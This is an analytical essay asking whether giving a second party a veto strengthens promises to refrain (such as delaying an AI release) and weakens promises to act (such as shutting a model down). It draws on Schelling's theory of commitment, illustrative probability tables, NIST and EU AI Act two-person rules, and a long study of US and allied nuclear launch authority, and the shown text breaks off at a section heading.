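# Do Shared Vetoes over AI Deployment and Shutdown Weaken Safety Commitments?

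## What a second veto does to a promise or a threat

Several people or bodies share a veto over an action when each of them can block it. Missile crews, allied governments and parliaments have all held such vetoes, and some AI companies now give one to a board or a safety committee. The usual argument for sharing is that one person can be rash, mistaken or corrupt, and a second person who has to agree will prevent some of the resulting bad decisions. A second veto also affects promises, because anyone who relies on a promise has to guess whether the people in control will keep it, and the veto changes who those people are.

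Suppose a company promises not to release a new AI model until it is safe, and to shut the model down if it proves dangerous after release. The company then gives a safety committee a veto over both steps, so the chief executive can neither release the model nor shut it down without the committee's consent. The veto makes the release promise look stronger, because both parties would have to agree to release an unsafe model, but it makes the shutdown promise look weaker, because either party can keep a dangerous model running by refusing to shut it down.

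The release promise is a commitment to refrain, which the company keeps by not doing something. The shutdown promise is a commitment to act, and so is a threat to retaliate. Either kind of commitment is credible to the extent that other people expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company. The company's case suggests the hypothesis that a second veto over an action weakens commitments to take that action and strengthens commitments to refrain from it. The arithmetic behind this hypothesis is simple, but it rests on assumptions that real committees can easily violate.

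### If-then commitments

AI companies often put both kinds of promise into one document. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described the general form, the if-then commitment: if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. In the primer's example, the capability that triggers the commitment (the "tripwire") is the ability to coach a malicious actor until they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

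Most of this commitment is a promise to refrain. But a developer that holds a model it may not store has to act, for example by deleting it. According to the primer, keeping the commitment also probably means pausing development once warning signs appear, which could require halting a training run already under way. A second veto could therefore strengthen the parts of a policy that require restraint and weaken the parts that require action.

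Somebody also has to decide whether the "if" has come true. Testers can't run the real experiment, which would involve people building weapons, so they use easier substitutes. The Carnegie Endowment suggests leaving a buffer by starting the restrictions when tests show that the tripwire is near, which means somebody must judge how near is near enough. If two bodies must agree on that judgement before any restriction begins, either can hold the restriction off, which weakens the promise even where a veto over release strengthens it.

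### Who can block what

*Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the computer security principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce this statically, by barring anyone from holding both roles, or dynamically, by checking at the moment of access. The two-person rule is a dynamic check in which any authorised user may take the first step of an operation and any other authorised user may take the next.

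NIST also calls the two-person rule dual authorization. Its *dual authorization* entry requires at least two authorised people to be present and act, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. A second signature from someone who cannot tell a safe release from an unsafe one would not count. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* gives insider threats as the reason for the control and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response, and elsewhere it describes an override, with an audit trail, for situations such as a threat to human life.

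European AI law also contains a two-person check. Paragraph 5 of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text as consolidated in July 2026, bars an organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate, and a wrong match in those fields can lead to a person's detention.

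Whether two people hold two vetoes depends on how the procedure combines their answers. An all-must-agree rule requires every holder's consent before the action happens, while an any-may-act rule requires only one holder's. Both are special cases of a k-of-n rule, under which the action happens if at least k of n holders consent. Blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals, so on a committee of three where any two can approve an action, blocking takes two members and no single member holds a veto. A body with only a right to be heard (consultation) has no veto either, because a veto requires a right of consent (concurrence). Every rule also needs a default for when the holders disagree or do not answer in time.

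### Why anyone believes a threat

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The seller knows this, so the buyer's announcement that he will pay no more than $16,000 carries little weight. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which the seller can see is more than the house is worth to him.

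The bet has a weakness that bears directly on vetoes. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The bet then holds only if that one person refuses. Schelling's answer was to bet with several people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation might cost too much. His political example is an American executive that negotiates under terms fixed by Congress, when Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change them. A king who needs his parliament's consent to break his word is in a similar position. Cancelling a commitment is itself an action, so a second veto over the cancellation makes the commitment firmer.

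A second veto affects a threat to act differently. Schelling considered threats that the threatener would rather not carry out, such as massive retaliation for a small encroachment. Once such a threat has failed to deter, both sides have a reason to call it off. The threatened party can foresee this, so any loophole it can see makes the threat less credible. If retaliation needs a second person's consent, that person is a visible loophole, because the threatened party can identify and contact them.

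Schelling therefore advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement in such threats. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, discusses ways of giving up one's choices, from burning the bridge behind an army to delegating authority to somebody bolder. He thought proposals to let theatre commanders use nuclear weapons were partly meant to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy. Such delegation works only if the bolder person can act alone. A bold commander with only a veto adds nothing to the threat, since he can refuse to fire but cannot make a hesitant president go ahead.

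To work, a threat must be credible, and it must also come with what Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, called a "corresponding assurance" that the victim can avoid the harm by complying. People who expect to suffer either way have no reason to obey. A threat therefore contains a commitment to act (if you defy us, we strike) and a commitment to refrain (if you comply, we don't). A second veto over the strike weakens the first commitment and strengthens the second.

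Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Schelling explained that companies benefit from this right because without it they could not credibly promise to repay a loan. A voluntary safety commitment with no regulator behind it gives outsiders no comparable power. An internal veto holder is a partial substitute, provided that the holder's consent is actually necessary and that the holder would sometimes withhold it.

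### The arithmetic

Suppose, for illustration, that a released model has proved dangerous and each veto holder would agree to shut it down with probability 0.9. A single holder would then keep a promise to shut it down 90% of the time. If two holders must agree and each decides independently, they would keep it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Now suppose an unsafe model is ready, commercial pressure is heavy, and each holder would agree to release it with probability 0.3. A single holder would break a promise not to release it 30% of the time, while two holders who must agree, again deciding independently, would break it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time.

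The same multiplication produces both results, though not in equal measure. Failures to shut down nearly double, from 10% to 19%, while broken release promises fall by 70%. Other rules give other pairs of numbers:

| Rule for taking the action (illustrative) | Dangerous model shut down | Unsafe model released |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 90% | 30% |
| Two holders, both must agree | 81% | 9% |
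| Two holders, either may act | 99% | 51% |
| Three holders, any two suffice | 97% | 22% |
| Two must agree, partly alike (correlation 0.5) | 85.5% | 19.5% |
| Two must agree, exactly alike | 90% | 30% |

If either holder may act alone, the shutdown promise is nearly certain to be kept, but the release promise is less than 50% likely to be. That makes the rule good for an emergency stop but terrible for a release. A company can use a different rule for each, which removes most of the conflict between the two promises.

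The committee of three keeps both promises more reliably than the single holder because each member is more likely than not to do the right thing in both situations, and two members can outvote a third who lapses. The hypothesized trade-off comes from requiring unanimity, which lets one lapse block a shutdown, rather than from sharing control as such.

All of these gains depend on the holders deciding separately. If each consents with probability p and their decisions have correlation r, the chance that both consent is p² + r × p(1 − p). This is p² when r = 0 and p when r = 1, so at full correlation the second veto has no effect. Correlation rises when the chief executive appoints the committee, when both holders read the same test report, or when both own shares in the company. The recital explaining the EU's biometric check, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two confirming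 persons to come from the same entity and one of them to be the person operating the system. They must verify separately, but two colleagues with one manager may still make the same mistake. Software checkers could be worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists homogeneity and correlated failures among the risks of systems made up of many AI agents, and two copies of one model checking each other would be an extreme case.

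However, a committee that always sides with the chief executive neither strengthens the release promise nor weakens the shutdown promise. A company can't cite the committee's independence to support its release promise and then assume the committee will agree to a shutdown.

A second veto makes a promise more credible only if outsiders know about it. If they believe that the chief executive decides alone, they put the chance of a broken release promise at 30% when it is really 9%. Schelling argued that, in general, tying one's own hands needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side can see it. Hiding the veto can make a threat more credible, however. An adversary who does not know that a second person must consent still expects retaliation 90% of the time, although the true figure is 81%, so the threat looks stronger than it is until somebody tests it. Even if outsiders can read a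 charter that gives a committee the power to refuse, they will find it much harder to tell whether the committee would ever use that power. If it wouldn't, they will put the chance of a broken promise at 9% when it is really 30%.

Bribes and pressure follow the same pattern as honest disagreement. Schelling remarked in passing that assigning watchmen in random pairs limits how far they can exploit bribes and protects them from threats. The same is true of requiring two consents for a release, because an investor who wants the model out has to win over both holders. But if a shutdown needs two consents, an investor who wants the model kept running has to win over only one.

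A threat also depends on assurance that the target will be spared if it complies. Suppose each holder would consent to a strike with probability p if the target defies them, and with probability q if it complies. The target's incentive to comply depends on the gap between these probabilities. With one holder the gap is p − q. With two independent holders who must agree, it is p² − q², or (p − q)(p + q), which is larger than p − q whenever p + q is greater than 1. If p is again 0.9 and q is 0.3, the second veto widens the gap from 0.60 to 0.72 and makes the threat more effective, even though a strike after defiance is less certain. But if the single holder could already be trusted to spare those who comply, say with q at 0.05, the gap falls from 0.85 to about 0.81. A second veto therefore strengthens a threat when the target mainly fears being struck despite complying, and weakens it when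 the target mainly hopes that nobody will dare to strike. The case where it strengthens the threat is the clearest exception to the hypothesis, and it comes from Schelling's own account of what a threat is.

### Consent to stop and consent to continue

In the cases so far, a model keeps running until both holders agree to stop it. A company could instead let the model run for a fixed period, after which it stops unless both holders consent to another. If each holder still wants a dangerous model stopped with probability 0.9, the model stops 81% of the time when both must agree to stop it. Under the fixed-period rule it stops 99% of the time, because it keeps running only if both holders make the wrong choice, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

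The effect of a second veto on release also reverses when the default changes. If an unsafe model stays unreleased until both holders consent, and each would consent with probability 0.3, it gets out 9% of the time. If a safety hold instead lapses after thirty days unless both holders renew it, and each would renew with probability 0.7, both renew 49% of the time and the model gets out the other 51%. The company has two vetoes in either case, and could say of both arrangements that "release decisions involve the chief executive and the safety committee".

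The difference between acting and refraining depends partly on how the company writes its procedures. A promise to shut a model down is also a promise not to keep running it, and whoever drafts the procedure chooses whether shutting it down or continuing to run it requires consent. A second veto favours the default, so it strengthens a promise when the default keeps the promise and weakens it when the default breaks it. Framing the hypothesis in terms of defaults means it no longer depends on what counts as an action.

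Defaults matter more when people are slow or hard to reach. One question Schelling listed about any negotiation was whether there is a status quo that a party can win simply by being unavailable. Under a consent-to-stop rule, a committee member who wants the model to keep running can block a shutdown without refusing, just by being away. If each holder answers in time with probability 0.95, the chance of a shutdown that needs both falls from 81% to about 73%. Under a consent-to-continue rule, a missed call counts as a stop, so the chance of a shutdown stays at about 99%. NIST's caution about dual authorization and immediate responses therefore applies to the consent-to-stop rule but hardly at all to the consent-to-continue rule.

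The drawback of consent-to-continue is false alarms. Suppose the model is safe but each holder would withhold consent with probability 0.1 at each review. A single holder stops the model at 10% of reviews, and two who must agree to continue stop it at 19%. With two holders, the chance that a safe model has stopped at least once after three reviews is close to half. A company with paying customers will be reluctant to accept that, and a hospital that depends on the model should be too, because stopping can also do harm. Hammond and colleagues include "rigidity and mistaken commitments" in their list of risks, and a stop that follows automatically from one official's absence could be an example. Whether consent-to-continue is worth the false alarms depends on how the harm from a dangerous model compares with the harm from idling a safe one.

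Under the EU AI Act, two people must agree before anyone acts on a biometric match, so if they disagree, nothing happens to the person identified. Paragraph 4 of the same article requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. It does not mention a second person who must agree to the interruption.

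## American nuclear launch: two people to turn the keys, one to give the order

A country with nuclear weapons wants them to work every time its leader legitimately orders their use, and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these aims the always/never dilemma. A lock or a second signature that guards against an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one, and a shortcut that makes retaliation more certain also makes it easier for a rogue officer to launch without authority. If the hypothesis is right, a second veto over a launch makes unauthorised use less likely but also makes it less certain that a legitimate order will be carried out.

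The United States requires two people to carry out a nuclear launch but only one, the president, to order it. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the president's sole authority to August 1945. After the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the military planned to drop a third atomic bomb on 19 August. President Truman told his commanders not to use another without his explicit approval, and in 1948 his National Security Council put in writing that the decision was the president's. Sole authority therefore began as a second veto, because Truman required his own consent for attacks the generals had already decided to carry out. Nobody required the president to get anyone else's consent.

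Later presidents sometimes relaxed the rule in favour of "always". Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time for a presidential decision, a practice known as pre-delegation. Kennedy and Johnson kept it for their top six or seven commanders in conditions such as a communications blackout. This meant an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off the president, but a mistaken commander could also start a nuclear war. Clinton reportedly cut back the practice after the Cold War, when his administration saw less need for such readiness.

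### From the president to the missile crew

A launch order would normally begin with a conference. If sensors detected an incoming attack, the president would speak to the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior military officer), legal advisers and others. The law does not require him to consult them, but Kos and Gibbons think the conference would have to happen anyway, partly because they help to authenticate the order. The advisers can argue with the president, but he does not need their agreement.

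The president would choose from a book of prepared options, which a military aide carries near him in a satchel known as the "football". He would prove his identity with codes on a laminated card, the "biscuit". The order would then go through the National Military Command Center to Strategic Command in Omaha, which controls the launch of nuclear weapons, and on to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers.

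Authentication establishes who is giving the order but doesn't test whether the order is wise. It also depends on one man and one card. According to reports that Kos and Gibbons collected, Carter's card went to the dry cleaner's in a suit, Clinton lost his for months, and Reagan's ended up in a hospital bag with his clothes after the attempt on his life. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2022 that a procedure exists to preserve presidential authority if the football is lost or stolen. Even so, these episodes are a reason to doubt that a single decision-maker is always the most dependable arrangement.

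Most of the remaining launch procedure is public for one weapon, the land-based Minuteman missile. Two officers share each underground launch centre. When a launch message arrives, they first "enable" the missiles, a step that an Air Force code controller compares to cocking a pistol in Wiese's article *The myth of the big red button*. To launch, both officers then turn their keys and switches at the same moment. The National Park Service's *ewo countdown* puts the two officers' switches at Delta One, a former launch centre, twelve feet apart, too far for one person to work both.

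Electronic locks add a check that does not depend on the crew's good behaviour. Permissive action links are switches that block the use of a weapon until someone enters the right code. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons stationed with NATO commands, citing the danger of an "individual psychotic", of hostile foreigners, and of American or allied forces acting on their own in a crisis or a battle. Minuteman's enabling code is a separate lock on the missile rather than the warhead.

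The Air Force and Blair (2015), a Princeton researcher who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, disagree about how well that lock worked in its early years. Blair maintained that the code was eight zeroes until 1977, that the crews knew it, and that their checklist required them to make sure the panel still showed zeroes before they enabled the missiles. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair answered with a 1973 technical manual, which gives eight zeroes as the normal setting, and a 1978 checklist, which for the first time includes a step for inserting an unlock code. The documents support him on the panel setting. The evidence for what crews would have done in a war is his own testimony and the absence of that step from the earlier checklist.

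The reason for the 1977 change is less contested, because Blair could quote the official history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force. The command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and it would let one officer sleep on duty to make up for the heavier rota. Because a sleeping officer could not watch a colleague, engineers removed the code from the launch centre, and from then on it arrived with the launch order. The new lock made up for the weaker two-person rule by preventing crews from launching on their own. They had to wait for somebody higher up to pass on the code, but nobody gained a new right to refuse a president.

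### How the launch centres vote

Wiese explains that when two officers turn their keys, they send a "launch vote" to the missiles, and that a launch takes two votes from two separate crews. At Delta One, according to the National Park Service, the second vote could come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post.

A squadron has fifty missiles and five launch centres, one for each flight of ten. A launch requires votes from any two centres, and both officers in a centre must agree before it can vote. Suppose each officer decides independently and would obey a valid order with probability 0.9. A given crew would then vote to launch 81% of the time, but at least two of the five crews would do so 99.4% of the time. Now suppose each officer had a one-in-a-hundred chance of joining an unauthorised launch. At least two full crews would join about once in ten million occasions.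 By having more crews than it needs, the squadron recovers nearly all the reliability lost to the two-person rule while keeping most of the safety.

A two-person rule gives less protection if the two people are not independent. Air Force Systems Command's *Fletcher Committee Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Study Group* (1961), a once-secret review of the original design, warned against multiplying individual probabilities of misconduct for people who live in similar conditions. The committee had no systematic data, but it observed that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. It also suggested requiring more than two people for Minuteman. Strategic Air Command used two for almost any operation involving nuclear weapons, but a bomber crew did not control fifty missiles at once.

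A lone crew cannot start a launch, but it can try to stop one by sending an inhibit command from its launch centre. If one such command were final, every crew would hold a veto. With five crews that each had a 5% chance of wrongly inhibiting a valid order, the order would fail 23% of the time. The 1961 committee wanted an inhibit command to return the system to its normal state automatically after a short delay, but insisted that the logic prevent any one launch officer from permanently blocking a launch. The Air Force's current account is consistent with that principle. According to Wiese, several launch centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch.

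The launch system may also have a timer. In October 2010 a squadron of fifty missiles in Wyoming lost contact with its launch centres for 45 minutes. In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, Blair wrote that after an illicit launch command the missiles would have waited "30 minutes or so" to give crews a chance to cancel it, and would then have accepted the command. One of the cases he had in mind was a single rogue crew. That is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's statement that one crew cannot launch by itself, and Blair did not explain how both could be true. If he was right, the apparent two-vote rule would in practice let one crew launch unless another objected within about half an hour. Wiese mentions no timer, so the claim rests on the word of Blair, a former launch officer who later studied launch safeguards for Congress and the Pentagon.

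### Checking an order and judging it

Several officers can block a Minuteman launch for a time, yet nobody in the American debate argues that they make the threat of retaliation less believable. This is because launch officers judge whether the message is authentic and the codes are right, not whether the president has chosen well. Two trained officers will nearly always both accept a real order and reject a false one, so requiring consent from several of them weakens the threat very little.

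The Air Force also selects for this through its Personnel Reliability Program, which keeps people away from nuclear weapons if they seem likely to launch without orders and, Wiese reports, if they seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered. An enemy who hopes to escape retaliation therefore gains little from knowing that several people must act, and none of those people is in a position to hear an appeal.

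Higher up the chain of command, it is less clear when officers can refuse an order. American officers must refuse illegal orders, and the law of armed conflict, with its tests of necessity, distinction and proportionality, also applies to nuclear weapons. Military planners draw up the options in the president's book with lawyers' advice, so an illegal order from the book should be unlikely. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, said that he and other senior leaders had a duty to resolve legal concerns before the order reached the crews. But *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (Singh, 2018) reports that when senators asked Kehler in 2017 what would happen if a president ignored legal advice, he replied that it would be a "very interesting constitutional situation".

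The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), from an American science advocacy group, states more categorically that once the president has given the order, no one in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully prevent the use of the weapons. Singh adds that a president can dismiss an official who obstructs him. Nevertheless, in the last days of the Nixon presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told military officials to halt any emergency order from the president that had not gone through him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Schlesinger had no legal authority to do this, and nobody knows whether the officers would have complied. An adversary therefore already faces some chance that a senior official would balk, but it cannot estimate how large that chance is.

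The best-known story of an officer using his own judgment is Soviet. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges to force the submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. In the popular version, firing it required the consent of three officers, and the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be travelling on B-59. The other submarines on the mission supposedly needed the consent of only two officers.

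Parts of this account are doubtful. The evidence for the order to ready the torpedo is mainly Orlov's memory, and other veterans of the mission have disputed it. They have also disagreed about the rules for using the torpedoes, so the requirement for three consents may be a later simplification. In a 1997 account, Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft were firing close by. He may have calmed the captain without holding any formal veto.

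If the popular account of Arkhipov is right, requiring one more person's consent prevented a catastrophe, as one would expect when the commitment is to refrain from acting. The requirement also did not weaken Soviet deterrence that day, because the Americans had not noticed the threat and so could not discount it. But Arkhipov would have been deciding whether a war had started, with no contact with Moscow to settle the question. A Minuteman officer does not have to decide that, and the American debate is about whether anyone besides the president should.

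### A second consent at the top

In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, the political scientist Rachel Whitlark (2019) makes the fullest case against requiring anyone else's consent to a president's launch order. She argues that deterrence works when an adversary expects the costs of attacking to outweigh the gains. If the president orders a launch and Congress refuses or delays, the weapons do not work when ordered, and the "always" half of the dilemma fails. Adversaries who foresee this will begin to doubt American readiness to fight and may try to exploit it. Allies may doubt it too, and some might then want nuclear weapons of their own. Whitlark objects to requiring cabinet members' consent for the same reason, though she concedes that they could act faster than Congress. She recommends instead that officials consult Congress in peacetime and that leaders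 practise the decisions they might face.

The reformers disagree about who should give the second consent. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed that the defence secretary or a designee certify that an order came from the president, and that the attorney general or a designee certify that it was legal. Crews already make the first kind of check. The second requires judgement, because an order's legality depends partly on whether the attack is necessary and proportionate.

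The Union of Concerned Scientists has favoured officials in the line of succession. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2018, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, then on its staff, and Steve Fetter proposed requiring the agreement of the vice president and the speaker of the House of Representatives. Both hold elected office, and the government already has to be able to find them quickly in case they must take over. Unlike Betts and Waxman's two certifiers, neither can be dismissed by the president.

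Other reformers would give the power to Congress as a whole. Senator William Fulbright tried in 1972 to forbid first use without congressional approval and lost 68 to 10. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have sponsored the best-known modern bill, which would require a declaration of war that expressly authorises a nuclear first strike. Singh counts 81 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate for the 2017 version, but neither chamber voted on it. House members reintroduced a similar bill in 2025. At about the same time, Dumbacher wrote in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that such bills had few co-sponsors and were unlikely to advance.

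Whitlark's objection covers two losses. Delay means that a holder who would agree cannot do so in time, while doubt means that a holder with plenty of time might still refuse. We can estimate them separately using the gap introduced earlier, between the chance of a strike if the adversary attacks and the chance if it holds back. The table compares a president acting alone with a president who needs two more people to agree, as both of the smaller proposals would require. We assume that each holder has a 0.01 probability of striking an adversary that has done nothing, and that the three decide independently.

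| Threat (illustrative figures) | Chance that one holder would strike after an attack | Gap, president alone | Gap, three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation, with time to consult | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Nuclear retaliation within minutes, each added holder reachable with probability 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| First use, after a conventional attack on an ally | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

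Requiring more consents weakens retaliation by delaying it, but does little harm when there is enough time, because nearly everyone would agree to retaliate. The threat of first use almost disappears even with unlimited time, because each consent holder is reluctant. Three officials looking at the same evidence would not decide independently, so the true losses would be smaller in every row. The pattern is still awkward for the reformers, most of whom want to leave retaliation alone and add consents for first use, where they weaken the threat most. They have to argue that the threat of first use is worth less than the protection the consents provide. On the same figures, the chance that the United States strikes an adversary that has done nothing falls from one in a hundred to one in a million.

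### Retaliation

A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. In that time, officials have to detect it, confirm the warning from several sources and brief the president. Dumbacher writes that this leaves him only a few moments to decide. Two more people would have to answer a call, hear the same briefing and agree within those moments. CSIS reported that a discussion group on nuclear command considered giving a second key to cabinet members or congressional leaders, but worried that limiting the president's authority might delay the response to an imminent attack and make the system more complex and uncertain.

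This is a strong argument against requiring a second consent to launch on warning, but it holds only if launching on warning is worth keeping. Blair (2018) warned that the launch procedure could push a president into "retaliating" against a false alarm. Giving two more people the right to refuse would make that mistake less likely if they had time to think, but with the same few minutes and the same faulty data, they would probably make it too. Dumbacher sees a newer risk that artificial intelligence could feed inaccurate information into warning and command systems.

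The president could instead absorb the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive, in which case delay matters far less. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching while under attack. But an attack may have killed someone whose consent is necessary, and if nothing happens without all three people, an enemy could block retaliation by killing any one of them. Designees and a line of succession reduce that danger, and Betts and Waxman's proposal includes designees. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, preferred to remove the options that make haste necessary by ending both first use and launch on warning, and to build a command system robust enough to retaliate after an attack.

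Dumbacher describes an intermediate proposal in which the president would decide on retaliation during the attack but order the military to wait until a set time to carry it out. The delay would leave time to discover a false alarm. She expects the military to resist the proposal on grounds of deterrence and assurance, and thinks any change to the president's power to retaliate is unlikely.

The bills in Congress exempt retaliation. Under the 2019 version, as Whitlark describes it, the president could use nuclear weapons without Congress's approval once he had determined that an enemy had launched a nuclear attack on the United States. Her scenario of Congress delaying while missiles are in flight therefore doesn't apply to that bill. But the exemption leaves the president as the sole judge of whether an attack has happened, so a president who believed a false alarm could legally launch.

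### First use

Feaver distinguished between situations in which "the military wakes up the president" and those in which the president wakes up the military. A president who proposes to use nuclear weapons first is usually in the second situation and has more time. Singh accepts that a short delay would do little harm there, except perhaps when an enemy attack seems imminent and the president wants to pre-empt it. He objects to involving Congress because it could deadlock, with the House authorising a strike and the Senate refusing. The debate would also be public, and he expects a rational adversary to act before it ended.

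Requiring Congress to authorise nuclear use publicly could make some nuclear threats less credible. During the 1991 Gulf War, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. Baker was bluffing, because the administration had privately ruled this out. If the law had required open authorisation by Congress, the Iraqis would have known that Congress had not given it. Singh concludes that a president could not credibly make such a threat under the Markey–Lieu bill. He acknowledges that analysts disagree about whether Baker's warning deterred anyone, so it is uncertain how much deterrence would be lost.

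Allies are the other reason for keeping the option. American and NATO doctrine has long allowed for using nuclear weapons first, originally because the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces in Europe. Allies without nuclear weapons rely on that commitment, and Dumbacher reports that they want the United States to remain willing to use nuclear weapons against adversaries who inflict extreme damage. A second veto weakens the commitment even if everyone involved is competent and honest, because a second person must also be willing to risk nuclear war for another country.

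Kos and Gibbons concluded that no president from Truman to Biden had seriously contemplated first use against another nuclear-armed state. They found that presidents made nuclear threats but did their best to avoid carrying them out. If adversaries know this, they already think American first use is very unlikely. In that case, the large proportional loss in the last row of the table comes from a threat that few people believed to begin with.

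Singh prefers Betts and Waxman's certificates, applied to first use only. He thinks they would preserve the president's command and spare the military from ruling on the legality of an order. But he says they could fail if a president appointed loyalists or relatives who would sign anything, canceled a requirement that rested only on an executive order, or dismissed an official who refused. In 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and resigned. A third official complied the same day, but Nixon lost much of his authority. Singh would accept a similar crisis if it stopped a nuclear strike, and he hopes the prospect of one would discourage a president from giving the order.

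The certificates also leave a large gap, because an attorney general who thought a strike legal but foolish would have to certify it. Betts and Waxman's arrangement therefore protects an adversary from an impostor or a plainly criminal order, but much less from a president's bad judgement. The vice president and the speaker, by contrast, could refuse a strike they thought unwise, so an adversary weighing an attack on an ally would have more reason to hope that one of them would say no.

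Whoever holds the second consent might also be more willing to approve a strike than reformers assume. Singh cites a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which most Americans supported a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if it spared American troops. Politicians who answer to that public might not refuse. Kos and Gibbons suggest that bearing the decision alone has had a sobering effect on presidents, and Singh says that certificates would offer a president political and legal cover. Together, these points imply that sharing the decision could make each person more willing to approve a strike. However, the effect would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. If a president deciding alone would approve an unwise strike one time in a hundred, three people deciding independently would each have to approve it about 22 times in a hundred for the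 risk to be the same. The safeguard is more likely to fail through deference to the president.

### Whether adversaries discount a shared decision

Whitlark's argument depends on what foreign leaders would believe, but she cites no case in which a leader discounted an American threat because several people had to agree to it. Singh also reasons from incentives to predict how rational adversaries would behave, and the CSIS group only recorded a concern. The reasoning is plausible, but the United States has never had a formal second veto at the top, so no adversary could have reacted to one.

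Some other countries share the decision to launch. Singh places the United States, Britain, France and North Korea at the highly centralised end of a range. China, India, Israel and Pakistan make the decision more collectively, and Russia seems to fall in between, though outsiders find it hard to tell who has the authority there. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers some other countries' systems distinctly less risky than sole authority.

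India has publicly promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it needs only a credible threat of retaliation. Requiring a collective decision does little to weaken that threat, because most veto holders would agree to retaliate. Pakistan is a harder test because it has made no such promise and relies on the threat of first use to offset India's larger conventional forces. American critics of a second veto expect such a threat to fail under shared control. India has fought limited engagements with Pakistan since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the threat has not deterred all fighting. But India may have judged the fighting too limited to provoke a nuclear response, whoever had to approve one. Many observers also believe that the army dominates Pakistan's nuclear decisions. If so, the number of people on the committee is a poor guide to the number of independent vetoes.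 Neither country's record shows whether adversaries take a nuclear threat less seriously when control is shared.

The evidence is slightly better on the assurance side, where Schelling's account of threats predicts that a second veto should help. In late 2020, American intelligence indicated that Chinese leaders feared President Trump would attack before he left office. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called Chinese military officials in October 2020 and January 2021 to tell them that Trump did not intend to attack. He later told the Senate that his task had been to de-escalate. The fear was of an attack in general, not specifically a nuclear one, and the public learned of it from American officials. But it was a fear of an unprovoked attack, which a second veto over first use would address. Milley could offer only his own assessment of the president's intentions, since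 he was not in the chain of command and no rule prevented the president from ordering a nuclear strike alone.

Kos and Gibbons suggest that a few members of Congress could take part in deliberations over first use. They describe this as a chance to weigh in on the costs and benefits, so a president could still order the strike over the members' objections. The threat to an adversary would therefore remain about as credible as it is now, and a government that feared an unprovoked attack would have little more reassurance than Milley was able to give.

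## Allied nuclear weapons under joint control

A foreign government once held a veto over some American nuclear warheads, although no American official has ever held a formal veto over a president's launch order. From 1959 to 1963, the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated Thor missiles in England under an all-must-agree rule, which required both British and American approval for a launch. Britain also had its own nuclear bombs, which it could use without American consent. Together, the British and American national forces followed an any-may-act rule, because an enemy had to worry about either government deciding to fire.

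### Two keys for Thor

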